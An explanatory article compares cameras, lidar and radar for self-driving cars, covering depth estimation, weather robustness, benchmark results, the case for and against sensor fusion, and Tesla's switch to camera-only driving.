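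Several frames give a better distance estimate than one, because the car's movement lets the camera see the scene from more than one position. Suppose the child stands still while the car drives 5 metres closer in half a second. The image grows from 80 to 96 pixels, so the starting distance must have been 5 × 96 / (96 − 80) = 30 metres, whatever the child's height. But if the child walks toward the car at 1.5 metres per second during that time, the same formula gives 26 metres. The formula fails completely for a car ahead driving at the same speed, because that car's image doesn't grow.

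A trained network can weigh all these cues, along with many that nobody has written down as a formula. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) reports depth estimates from single images on KITTI with an average error of about 5%, or 1.5 metres at 30 metres. That average can still include a few errors as large as the 42% error from the mistake about the child's height. Gasperini (2024), in *Strategies Towards Reliable Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving*, lists moving objects, bad weather and poor light as systematic problems for estimating depth from one camera, and uses radar during training to improve the estimates for moving objects.

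Detectors that carry information from frame to frame are fairly precise about the objects they find. Käppeler and colleagues ran one such detector, Sparse4Dv3, on nuScenes, and its boxes were 0.54 metres off on average. But this average includes only boxes within 2 metres of the real object, because nuScenes counts larger errors as misses. The researchers' own detector, which used a lidar map of the buildings, kerbs and signs from earlier trips through the same streets, had an average error of 0.48 metres without a lidar on the car.

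### Fog, rain, snow and darkness

Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which fog reduces an object's contrast to 5%. If visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast (the square root of 0.05) in a camera image. A lidar pulse travels those 50 metres twice, so its return is only 5% as strong as it would be in clear air. The lidar can measure distance precisely by timing this return, but only if the return is strong enough to detect.

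Fog also adds false returns. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) parked one to three cars 10 to 20 metres from a lidar, blew artificial fog in between, and examined the laser directions that should have hit a car. A typical lidar keeps only the two or three strongest peaks in the returning light, so it can miss the car when fog droplets near the sensor produce stronger peaks.

The researchers graded the fog by how much of the car's normal peak intensity remained. With at least 70% left, the car's return was among the three strongest peaks in 87.1% of directions. This fell to 65.8% with 40% to 70% left, and to 34.9% with less than 40% left. In the densest fog, a lidar that kept only the strongest peak would have registered the car in 11.6% of directions. Much of the lost information is still in the raw signal, so lidars that keep the whole signal might recover some of it. The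 fog was machine-made and hung in patches in front of the cars, so the percentages may not apply to natural fog.

The K-Radar dataset allows a comparison of the three sensors on real roads. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) describes a single model that can run on any combination of a front camera, a lidar and a 4D radar. The table gives the model's average precision for sedans up to 72 metres ahead when it uses each sensor alone.

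| Weather | Camera | Lidar | 4D radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14.9 | 73.0 | 40.7 |
| Overcast | 7.7 | 86.1 | 58.8 |
| Fog | no result | 92.9 | 84.4 |
| Rain | no result | 64.3 | 41.0 |
| Sleet | no result | 64.9 | 45.9 |
| Light snow | no result | 86.0 | 66.1 |
| Heavy snow | no result | 54.5 | 56.5 |

The recordings for each kind of weather contain different traffic, so comparisons down a column mean little. Lidar doesn't work better in fog than in clear air, for example, even if its score is higher there. Comparisons across a row are safer. Lidar leads radar by 32 points in normal weather and by 8.5 in fog, but trails it by 2 in heavy snow. For buses and trucks in heavy snow, radar scores 51.2 and lidar 37.8. One reason lidar does worse in heavy snow is that snow can pile up on the sensor and block its forward view.

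The camera's very low scores are weaker evidence about cameras in general, because the model used a single front camera with its image reduced to 704 by 256 pixels. The researchers also trained the camera part only on normal and overcast scenes because they considered the images of little use in bad weather.

Park and colleagues measured on the same dataset how much lidar adds to a detector that already has a camera and radar. Scored here with a stricter overlap rule, adding lidar raised average precision by about 31 points in normal weather (from 39.9 to 71.1) but only about 9 points in heavy snow (from 40.4 to 49.1).

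A camera in fog can also cause false alarms. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compares a model that describes traffic scenes in words from camera images with models that do so from radar. In fog and snow, the camera model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it reports things that aren't there, was above 90%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow. The radar models' scores stayed above 0.44 in all weather, even though the models had never trained on the fog and light-snow recordings.

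Researchers can compare conditions on the same scenes by altering the images. *UniDA3D* (2026) describes night, haze and rain versions of all 6,019 validation samples in nuScenes, so a difference in score can't come from different traffic. The results depend on how realistic the alterations are, since real darkness removes detail that an editing program may leave in.

In principle, lidar and radar have a clear advantage over cameras in darkness. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review, rates cameras "medium" at night and lidar and radar "high". In fog, it rates both cameras and lidar "poor" and only radar "high". Adding lidar to a car's cameras therefore helps a lot in darkness but much less in fog, where both can fail at the same time.

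### The gap in good conditions

The nuScenes dataset, which contains 1,000 scenes of mostly ordinary driving in Boston and Singapore, shows how far cameras lag behind lidar in detecting objects. A detection counts as correct if the centre of its box is within a set distance of the real object's centre. The final score, mean average precision (mAP), averages the results for distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

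The strongest recent camera-only result here is an mAP of 60.9, from *Foundation4D* (2026). *GhostPoint* (2026) reports 67.5 for a lidar-only detector. The gap of about 7 points is approximate because the two papers may not have used the same part of the dataset. In May 2025, the top 67 methods on the nuScenes leaderboard all used lidar, according to *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025).

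Camera detectors have caught up with older lidar detectors. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), CenterPoint, a standard lidar detector from 2021, scores 59.6, slightly below the camera detector Foundation4D. Much of the recent improvement in camera detectors seems to come from training in 3D geometry. A detector built on a large network with general image training scored 49.9, while detectors built on two networks of the same size with training in 3D geometry both scored above 56.

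The benchmark favours cameras in one respect, because it scores cars only up to 50 metres away and pedestrians up to 40, and camera errors grow quickly beyond that. On Argoverse 2, another public dataset, Käppeler and colleagues measured an mAP of 37.6 for Sparse4Dv3 within 50 metres and 24.4 within 150 metres. The longer range matters on freeways, where stopping takes about 100 metres.

In other respects nuScenes favours lidar, because it leaves out objects with no lidar or radar points, even if they are plainly visible in the images. There can be many such objects at long range. *CLOCs-R* (2026) notes that camera data doesn't help with them if the method works by attaching image labels to lidar points.

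The usual scores also penalise distance errors equally whether the detector places an object too close or too far away. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues that placing it too far away is more dangerous. Placing a child too close may make the car brake early, but placing the child 12 metres too far away can be fatal. The paper finds that the standard error measures penalise camera detectors more heavily than a measure that accounts for this difference.

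### People drive with their eyes

People drive without lidar or radar, so visible light must carry enough information to drive as well as a person, as long as something as capable as a human brain interprets it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued for years that cameras must therefore be enough for a car. But human driving doesn't show whether today's cameras capture as much as an eye, or whether today's networks get as much out of the images as a brain would.

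Human eyes outperform car cameras in some ways but not others. The centre of the eye resolves detail equivalent to about 60 pixels per degree, while a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels has 35. But the eye is this sharp only in a patch about 2 degrees wide, and a camera with a longer lens can match it. Eyes adapt to light levels from starlight to midday sun, although adjusting to the dark can take half an hour. A driver can lean forward to look past a parked van, fold down the visor or wipe the windscreen. Most car cameras can't move and need built-in cleaning to remove mud.

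Two eyes are poor at measuring long distances. They are about 6.5 centimetres apart, and if a person can detect a difference in direction of 20 arcseconds (about 1/180 of a degree), the error in judging distance by stereo vision is nearly 4 metres at 50 metres and 15 metres at 100 metres. Drivers manage without an accurate distance to everything, and one cue they can use is how fast an image grows. When the child's image in the earlier example grows from 80 to 96 pixels in half a second, the time left before the car arrives is 0.5 × 80 / 16 = 2.5 seconds. This calculation requires neither the distance nor the child's height. Software can do it with a camera, which gives the argument some support.

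The brain is harder to replace. A driver recognises a child by body proportions, school bag and movement, and so doesn't mistake the child for an adult farther away. The driver also knows that a child may run after a ball. In that example, the camera measured the child's height in pixels correctly, but the software misinterpreted it. Lidar would have given the right distance even if the software had still taken the child for an adult. Measuring distance directly is most valuable where recognition is weakest, so machines need it more than people, who recognise things very well.

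Cameras also have advantages over eyes. Waymo's 13 cameras cover every direction at once, while a driver who checks one side of a junction can lose track of a motorcycle on the other. Cameras can also sit much farther apart than eyes, and a spacing of 1.5 metres cuts the stereo depth error at 100 metres from 8.3 metres to 1.7. Cameras this far apart must stay precisely aligned, because a twist of 0.01 degrees shifts the image by a third of a pixel.

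A camera system that matched human vision perfectly would still share its limits. Fog reduces contrast by the same proportion for an eye and a camera, and a driver on an unlit road may not see a pedestrian in a dark coat until the headlights reach them. A camera-only car can slow down in these conditions, as a careful driver would. Builders have reason to pay for a sensor people don't have if they want the car to do better than that, or to drive safely with a network that interprets scenes less well than a person does.

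## Combining sensors: what another sensor adds and when it does harm

A second sensor may detect a person the first one missed, or report a person who isn't there. Decision theory shows that the best combination of two sensors never does worse on average than the best use of one. Much of the dispute over lidar and radar is about how far real software falls short of that ideal.

### The best rule with two observations

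A car has to choose between braking and driving on. A decision rule assigns one of these actions to every possible camera image. Each outcome has a loss, and the best rule has the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over all situations, weighted by their probability. Now the car also gets a lidar measurement.

1. Take the best rule that uses only the camera.
2. Treat it as a rule for both sensors that chooses the same action whatever the lidar measures. Its expected loss stays the same.
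3. The best rule for both sensors is at least as good as every other rule for both, including this one. Its expected loss therefore can't be higher than that of the best camera rule.

I. J. Good made this kind of argument in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He also showed that the extra observation strictly lowers the expected loss if some possible result would make a different action better. David Blackwell had proved a more general theorem in the early 1950s. It states that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second can be produced from the first by discarding or scrambling information. Discarding the lidar data from a camera and lidar pair leaves the camera data, so the pair is at least as good as the camera alone for every decision.

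Suppose that, given the camera image, the chance that a person is in the lane is 4%. Hitting a person counts as a loss of 100, braking unnecessarily as 5 and the right action as 0. The expected loss is 0.04 × 100 = 4 for driving on and 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 for braking, so the car drives on.

An added lidar might report something solid 90% of the time if a person is there and 10% of the time if not. A report raises the chance of a person to 27%, so the car should brake. Without a report, the chance falls to 0.5%, so the car should drive on. The expected loss is now 0.96 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.48 from needless braking and 0.04 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.4 from missed people, for a total of 0.88 instead of 4.

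The proof assumes that the software uses the best rule and has the true probabilities, and that the second observation costs nothing and causes no delay. Real systems don't fully meet any of these conditions. Suppose spray from a truck makes the lidar report something solid 80% of the time when the lane is empty, while the software still assumes 10%. The car brakes at every report, and the expected loss becomes 0.96 × 0.8 × 5 + 0.4 = 4.24, compared with 4 for the camera alone. Software with the correct figure would ignore these reports, and the expected loss would stay at 4.

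Delay depends heavily on the detector's design. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar et al., 2026) timed two detectors that combine cameras and lidar on the same graphics card. BEVFusion, which many researchers use as a baseline, took 71 milliseconds per frame, and UniBEV took 417. A car at 65 mph travels about 2 metres in 71 milliseconds and 12 metres in 417. A camera-only car would avoid only part of this delay, because it also has to process its images.

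### Two detectors that share mistakes

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the probability is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where p is each detector's miss rate. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that the detectors always miss the same people.

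| Correlation | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

With a correlation of 0.1, each detector misses about one in ten of the people the other misses. The pair still fails only a tenth as often as a single detector, but 100 times as often as an independent pair would. These two detectors would need a correlation below about 0.02 to meet the earlier error budget of one missed encounter in 50,000.

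A single shared condition can produce a higher correlation than that, through what engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each detector misses 9% of people, and the rest happen in clear air, where each misses 1 in 10,000. Each detector's overall miss rate is still about 1 in 1,000. Even if the misses are independent within fog and within clear air, both detectors miss about 0.8% of people in fog (0.09 × 0.09). Over all encounters, both miss about 1 person in 12,000, compared with one in a million if their misses were independent overall.

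In the example so far, the car brakes when either detector reports a person, so it also brakes for either detector's false alarms. If each detector reports a nonexistent person at 1 in 1,000 empty crossings, the car brakes needlessly at almost 1 in 500. Requiring both detectors to agree cuts needless braking to 1 in a million if the false alarms are independent, but the car then misses almost 1 person in 500.

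Software can do better by combining the evidence before it decides. Suppose a person is at a given spot in one case out of 1,000. A faint shape in the image and a few lidar points are each 20 times as likely if a person is there as if no one is. Either clue alone gives a 2% chance of a person, below the 4.8% at which braking becomes the better choice in the earlier example. If the clues are independent, the two together are 400 times as likely if a person is there, and the chance of a person rises to 29%.

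In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how independent the mistakes of real networks are. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. When both networks in a pair learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of just above 0.7 on both tasks. Training them on separate images lowered this to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, while changing the network's design or starting weights made hardly any difference. On the letters where the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, so comparing two such networks would rarely expose a confident mistake.

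To imitate different sensors, the researchers gave five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from five angles, and the correlation between their errors fell to about 0.25. A real camera and lidar differ more than two views of a digit do, so their errors might be less correlated, though fog affects both. The five networks got about a quarter of the digits wrong, so this correlation may not apply to a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000.

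Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks with a penalty for shared errors. On letters, the strongest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, adding almost one percentage point to the pair's combined accuracy of 93.5%.

Redundancy could also reduce the data needed for testing. By the most favourable estimate of Gottschalk and colleagues, showing directly that a perception system is safe enough takes 1.5 trillion labelled frames. If the system has two parts that fail independently, 52 million frames are enough, because each part only has to meet the square root of the permitted failure rate (for example, 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million). With a correlation of just 0.01 between their failures, the number rises to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough also takes about as much data as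 testing the whole system directly.

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, relies on this kind of separation. One of its subsystems uses only cameras and the other only lidar and radar, and the company multiplies their chances of missing a critical object. According to an article on MacSurfer, Mobileye argued that if each subsystem makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, the two together should do so at most once in about a billion hours. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each subsystem needs tens of thousands of hours of test data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges sensor data early.

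In another Mobileye article, Amnon Shashua, the company's chief executive, compares the two subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. But a single cause, such as falling into water, could disable both phones. If the subsystems' failures had a correlation of 0.1, both would fail together about once in 300,000 hours, 3,000 times as often as multiplying their failure rates suggests. The MacSurfer article also questions the assumption that the failures are independent. Even if they are not, Mobileye's design has an advantage, because the car can keep driving on one subsystem if the other breaks down. Shashua says that a car with early fusion would have to stop immediately.

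Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, measured the effect of a single cause that degrades both sensors. They added heavy artificial fog, snow or motion blur to nuScenes recordings, first to one sensor's data and then to both. BEVFusion's mAP on the original recordings was 68.5.

| Corruption | Lidar affected | Cameras affected | Both affected |
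|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 63.3 | 65.9 | 58.9 |
| Snow | 64.8 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| Motion blur | 57.6 | 64.2 | 50.8 |

In all three cases, the loss with both sensors affected is larger than the two separate losses combined. Snow causes a loss of 3.7 points when it affects only the lidar, 5.5 when it affects only the cameras, and 12.1 when it affects both. Each sensor normally makes up for some of the other's gaps, but it can't when its own data is bad.

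### The case against more sensors

In August 2025, Uber's chief executive said that a combination of cameras, radar and lidar was probably the right solution. According to Teslarati, Elon Musk replied that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention" and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He added that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer.

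Conflicting sensor readings are a problem for a car that has a second to act. Suppose the camera image shows an empty lane while the radar reports a stationary object. If the car brakes, it may be braking for a bridge and get hit from behind. If it always follows the camera, the radar is useless. If it follows whichever sensor has the higher score at each moment, it may brake and release several times on the same approach.

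But the system doesn't have to trust the same sensor every time the two disagree. Suppose a stopped car blocks the lane on 1 approach in 1,000, and the radar detects it 95% of the time. Under a bridge on a clear day, the radar also reports an object on half the approaches where the lane is empty, while the camera detector misses only 1 stopped car in 1,000. If the radar reports an object and the camera detector doesn't, the chance of a stopped car is about 1 in 500,000, and the approaching vehicle should drive on.

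Now suppose there is fog and no bridge. The camera detector misses 60% of stopped cars, and the radar gives a false report 1% of the time. When the two disagree as before, the chance of a stopped car is now 5.4%, which is high enough to justify braking with the losses assumed earlier. Removing the radar would end the disagreement, but the vehicle would then get no warning of a stopped car that the camera detector missed.

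Software can settle disagreements about distance in a similar way, by averaging the measurements with each weighted by one over the square of its typical error. If the camera puts a pedestrian at 30 metres with a typical error of 3 metres, and the lidar at 27 metres with an error of 0.1 metres, the lidar gets 900 times the weight and the result is 27.0 metres. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates such errors for every cell of its grid. The method fails if the estimates are wrong. If the lidar pulse bounced off fog 12 metres away and the software still assumes an error of 0.1 metres, the result is 12.0 metres and the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

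Musk's objection therefore holds where the software can't detect when a sensor is unreliable, and it may then be better to switch off a poor radar. False braking is likewise a serious problem if the software acts on every report, but a smaller one if it weighs the evidence. Neither is a good argument against lidar and radar in general. Tesla's own engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep the radar (Electrek, 2025).

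Musk also said that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because of sensor conflict. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing its cars on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo's robotaxis later used freeways too, although the company has since paused this.

A stronger objection is that calibration drifts. To combine a camera with a lidar, the software must know exactly where each one points. Narayanan and colleagues cite studies in which heat, vibration and stress on the mounts shifted the sensors' alignment by 0.5 to 2 degrees in vehicles on the road. At a distance of 50 metres, a 2-degree error displaces a point by 1.7 metres, enough to move a pedestrian's image features from the pavement into the lane.

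Dong and colleagues simulated an error of 2 degrees and 20 centimetres in the lidar's alignment, and BEVFusion's mAP fell from 69.2 to 46.8. Five other fusion detectors scored between 45 and 53. A lidar-only detector would presumably lose some accuracy too, because a misaligned lidar would shift its boxes. A builder who adds a sensor has to monitor its alignment for the life of the car. Leaving out lidar reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it, since a car with several cameras must keep those aligned as well.

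The cost argument against lidar has become much weaker. When Tesla dropped radar in 2021, IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that Musk had long criticised lidar as too expensive. Hesai has announced a price of $200 for its ATX lidar. At that price, eight units would add 0.8 cents per mile to a car that lasts 200,000 miles. Robotaxis need some units that are more expensive, and every extra sensor takes engineering work, but a robotaxi operator can spread that work over thousands of cars.

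A network can also fail to learn to use one of its sensors. *Modality Competition* (2022) analyses networks that train on several kinds of input, or modalities, at once. Such a network learns to use the modalities that happen to better match the random starting weights in their own part of the network, and may barely learn to use the others. Roughly, training changes the weights to reduce the remaining error, so once the network can predict most of the labels from one modality, there is little error left for it to reduce by learning from the rest. The combined network can then do worse than one trained on a single modality.

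The paper's experiment classifies items using pictures and text, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is in driving. The objection is still valid, because the value-of-information result concerns the best possible rule, which training may never find. But the paper's analysis applies to joint training, so a builder can avoid the problem by first training a separate detector for each sensor.

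### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Fusion designs differ mainly in how much processing each sensor's data goes through before the software combines it.

Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw data. For example, the software matches each lidar point to its place in the image and attaches the colour or class label found there. This preserves fine detail, but a small misalignment can give a pedestrian's label to points on the wall behind. If the lidar fails, there are no points to colour or label.

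In feature-level fusion, a network first converts each sensor's data into features. BEVFusion joins these on a bird's-eye grid, as described in the first section. TransFusion, another detector, uses lidar features to propose where objects might be, then adds image features from those places. A feature-level network can learn to combine weak clues from both sensors, but Dong and colleagues warn that corrupted features from one sensor can contaminate the shared result.

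Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges the resulting lists of objects, as in Mobileye's design. Each detector can work alone, and engineers can test it separately. But if each detector reports only objects that clear its own threshold, it discards faint clues before they can be combined. The shape and the lidar points that together gave a 29% chance of a person would never reach the merging step.

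### When a sensor is missing or its data is damaged

Researchers test fusion detectors by corrupting nuScenes recordings. The nuScenes-C test set adds weather, noise and misalignment, while nuScenes-R simulates sensor failures. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) lists the mAP of several detectors after one kind of sensor is lost completely.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar data | No camera images |
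|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.4 | 63.2 |

All six detectors rely far more on lidar than on cameras. TransFusion scores zero without lidar because it then has no proposals to which it could add image features. Even MoME, which was built to cope with sensor failures, scores only 42.4 without lidar, well below the 60.9 of the best camera-only detector in the previous section. A car whose lidar fails would probably do better to switch to a separate camera-only detector.

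A detector can perform worse with damaged data from a sensor than with no data from it. Thai and colleagues also tested MoME with lidar crosstalk, in which stray laser pulses create false points, and its mAP fell to 10.8. A version of MoME that ignored the lidar would have scored 42.4. The weakness may be specific to MoME, since three other fusion detectors still scored 67 to 69 points under crosstalk. However, their scores are averages over five levels of severity, while MoME's is for the second level only.

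Tests with thinned-out lidar data have given conflicting results. When Dong and colleagues removed most of the lidar's 32 beams, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 69.2 to 12.1 and SparseFusion's from 70.5 to 5.2, although all six cameras still worked. But Ding and colleagues measured 47.3 for BEVFusion with four beams left, and Thai and colleagues list 49.8 for SparseFusion. The teams may have removed the beams in different ways, so the near-total collapse could be partly due to Dong and colleagues' method.

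Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, compare detectors with different sensors in the simulated weather of nuScenes-C.

| Detector | Sensors | Original | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | cameras | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
| FUTR3D | both | 64.2 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 53.2 |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
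| SARFusion | both | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 |

FUTR3D scores 5 points higher than the lidar-only CenterPoint on the original recordings but 3 points lower in snow, where its camera images seem to do more harm than good. This is the only such reversal that Zhao and colleagues report, and the other fusion detectors they tested beat CenterPoint in all weather. But CenterPoint dates from 2021, and a newer lidar-only detector might beat more of them.

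The MultiCorrupt test set has ten kinds of damage at three levels of severity. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) used five of them and scored detectors by NDS, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. BEVFusion scored 70.3 on undamaged data. At the highest severity, its score fell to 30.5 with fewer lidar beams, 34.5 in fog, 42.4 with misaligned sensors, 46.8 when the sensors' data came from different moments and 49.9 with motion blur. It kept 75% of its undamaged score on average across all levels.

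### Repairs

One remedy is to train with missing sensors. Essl and colleagues retrained BEVFusion on three versions of each sample, with both sensors, only lidar and only cameras. They also made the network average the lidar and camera features instead of joining them end to end, so its later layers receive the same format when one set is missing. The table gives mAP.

| | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
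|---|---|---|---|
| Original BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| Retrained version | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

The lidar data alone was good enough for a score of 64.5, but the original network had never learned to work without images. Its score of 1.1 on cameras alone fits modality competition but doesn't prove it, because its training had never included an empty lidar grid either. Retraining helped much less when data was damaged instead of missing. After retraining, the detector kept on average 76.8% of its NDS on undamaged data, up from 74.9%.

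Another approach is to choose which sensors to use for each object. The SARFusion detector has one branch for cameras, one for lidar and one for both. A small network called a router picks a branch for each candidate object, based on the overall conditions and the data around that object. A distant pedestrian with few lidar points can go to the camera branch while a nearby car goes to the lidar branch.

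The three branches need the router. On undamaged data, Zhao and colleagues measured an mAP of 70.7 for a single fused branch and only 52.4 for three branches without a router. Adding the router raised the score to 70.8, and including the overall conditions raised it to 71.1. The branches also have to be trained before the router. Training everything at once gave 65.7, and the researchers suggest that the router made unstable choices before the branches had become reliable. SARFusion scores 69.2 in fog, 15 points above BEVFusion, but Dong and colleagues list 67.9 for MoME in nuScenes-C fog, so SARFusion's lead over other robust designs may be small.

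Ding and colleagues' network first separates what both sensors can measure, such as an object's position and size, from what only one of them provides. Three subnetworks, called experts, then process the camera features, the lidar features and both together, and the network gives more weight to the experts it estimates to be more reliable. Although trained only on undamaged data, it scored 22.8 with a single lidar beam, compared with 11.3 for BEVFusion. With heavy snow on both sensors, its lead was only 2 points (58.4 against 56.4).

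Engineers can also add a small repair network to a finished detector and leave the rest unchanged. Thai and colleagues raised MoME's average score over 21 kinds of damage from 62.2 to 63.2 this way, but its score on undamaged data fell by half a point. The addition didn't help when the lidar data was missing entirely. Dong and colleagues raised BEVFusion's score from 58.8 to 63.2 in simulated low light. On recordings from their own test car, which totaled only 200 frames, BEVFusion's score rose from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night.

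These repairs work only if at least one sensor has registered the object. If heavy snow hides a pedestrian from both the cameras and the lidar, the car needs a sensor that still works in snow, or it has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can still check.

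## Removing radar: Tesla's camera-only system in poor visibility

Tesla began building cars without radar in 2021, although sun glare doesn't affect radar and fog affects it far less than it affects a camera. This is the best-documented case of a carmaker removing a sensor, because federal investigators have since examined a series of crashes in glare, fog and dust. The cars were running Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which requires a human to watch the road.

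### From radar to cameras alone

Tesla put a front radar in all its cars from October 2014, at first only to support the camera. In 2016 it gave radar a larger role, announcing in a blog post reproduced by Electrek that radar could now serve as a "primary control sensor" without confirmation from the camera. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla considered radar good in smoke and rain but worse than a camera at detecting people, and warned that the bottom of a soda can could appear on radar as a large, dangerous object.

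By April 2021, Elon Musk saw little use for radar. Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot* quotes his post that radar must meaningfully improve the signal-to-noise ratio to be worth the complexity of integrating it. From May, new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America came without radar. These cars lacked some functions at first. Electrek reported that Tesla limited Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature, to 75 mph and made the cars keep a longer distance from the traffic ahead. The 75 mph cap lasted until May 2022, according to Electrek (2022).

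Model S and Model X followed in 2022, and Tesla also stopped using radars in cars already on the road. The service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023) instructs technicians to unplug the radar in 2021 and 2022 Model S cars, cap the cable and change the car's radar setting to "none". Tesla classed the work as unrelated to safety.

### The comparison behind the decision

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained the decision to remove radar at a conference in June 2021. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), he said that the camera system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise". When a car ahead braked hard, for example, the radar lost track of it and had to detect it again. Under bridges, the radar caused needless slowdowns. The new camera network reacted to a stationary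 vehicle at 180 metres, compared with 110 for the old system. A car at 65 mph needs about 100 metres to stop, so the earlier reaction adds a useful margin.

Tesla used radar to help train the camera-only network that replaced it. The company collected a million ten-second videos containing six billion labelled objects. The labelling software could run through each video forwards and backwards, and it used radar data to check the results. Engineers then ran the new network silently in customers' cars and compared its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. More than 200 triggers flagged videos for closer inspection, including disagreement between camera and radar, which a car without radar can't detect.

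Karpathy claimed that Tesla's new camera-only system had higher precision and recall than the previous system, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. But the previous system used older software as well as radar. The new software could be better and still improve with radar data. To test whether radar itself did harm, Tesla would have had to compare the new network with an equally well-developed version that also used radar.

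The result might also depend on the type of radar. The one in the Model S bulletin is a conventional Continental unit. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He argued that no such radar existed at the time and that combining vision with ordinary radar was less safe than using vision alone. High-resolution imaging radar is now widely available, so his first objection no longer holds.

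Another likely motive was collecting data. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell, told IEEE Spectrum that cameras are so cheap that Tesla can put its technology in every car it sells and collect recordings from all of them. Those recordings may eventually produce a better network, but they don't help current cars in poor visibility.

The closest thing to an independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Krisher (2021) reported that the institute and Consumer Reports withdrew their top endorsements when Tesla dropped the radar. The institute then tested a camera-only Model 3, which earned the same ratings as the earlier version with radar, according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award*. It got the top rating for avoiding other vehicles and the second-best for avoiding pedestrians. This is good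 evidence that cameras were enough for automatic emergency braking on a test track, but it provides little evidence about fog or glare, where radar would have its largest advantage.

### How a car detects that its cameras can't see

Along with the camera-only system, Tesla introduced degradation detection, software that checks whether the camera images are still good enough to drive by. Such software typically looks for low contrast, blur, large overexposed areas and similar defects. A trained network turns these into a degradation score, and if the score stays above a threshold for long enough, the car warns the driver, slows down or hands over control.

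Tesla hasn't published how its own version works. But in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, asked the company for the thresholds, misses and false alarms of two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Tesla's software therefore probably follows the same pattern.

A camera system can't easily detect when its view is obscured, because a truck hidden by fog produces the same output as an empty road. In both cases the system draws no box, not even one with a low score. The rest of the image may still look clear. If visibility is 60 metres, lane markings 15 metres ahead keep 47% of their contrast, while a car 60 metres ahead keeps only 5%. Software that checks whether it can find the lane would report no problem, although a car at 65 mph couldn't stop within 60 metres. Glare causes a similar problem when it overexposes the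 small part of the image that contains the car ahead.

Radar makes this check easier. If radar detects a moving vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera network detects nothing there, something is probably wrong with the camera's view. Without a second kind of sensor, the software has to recognise a bad image from the image itself.

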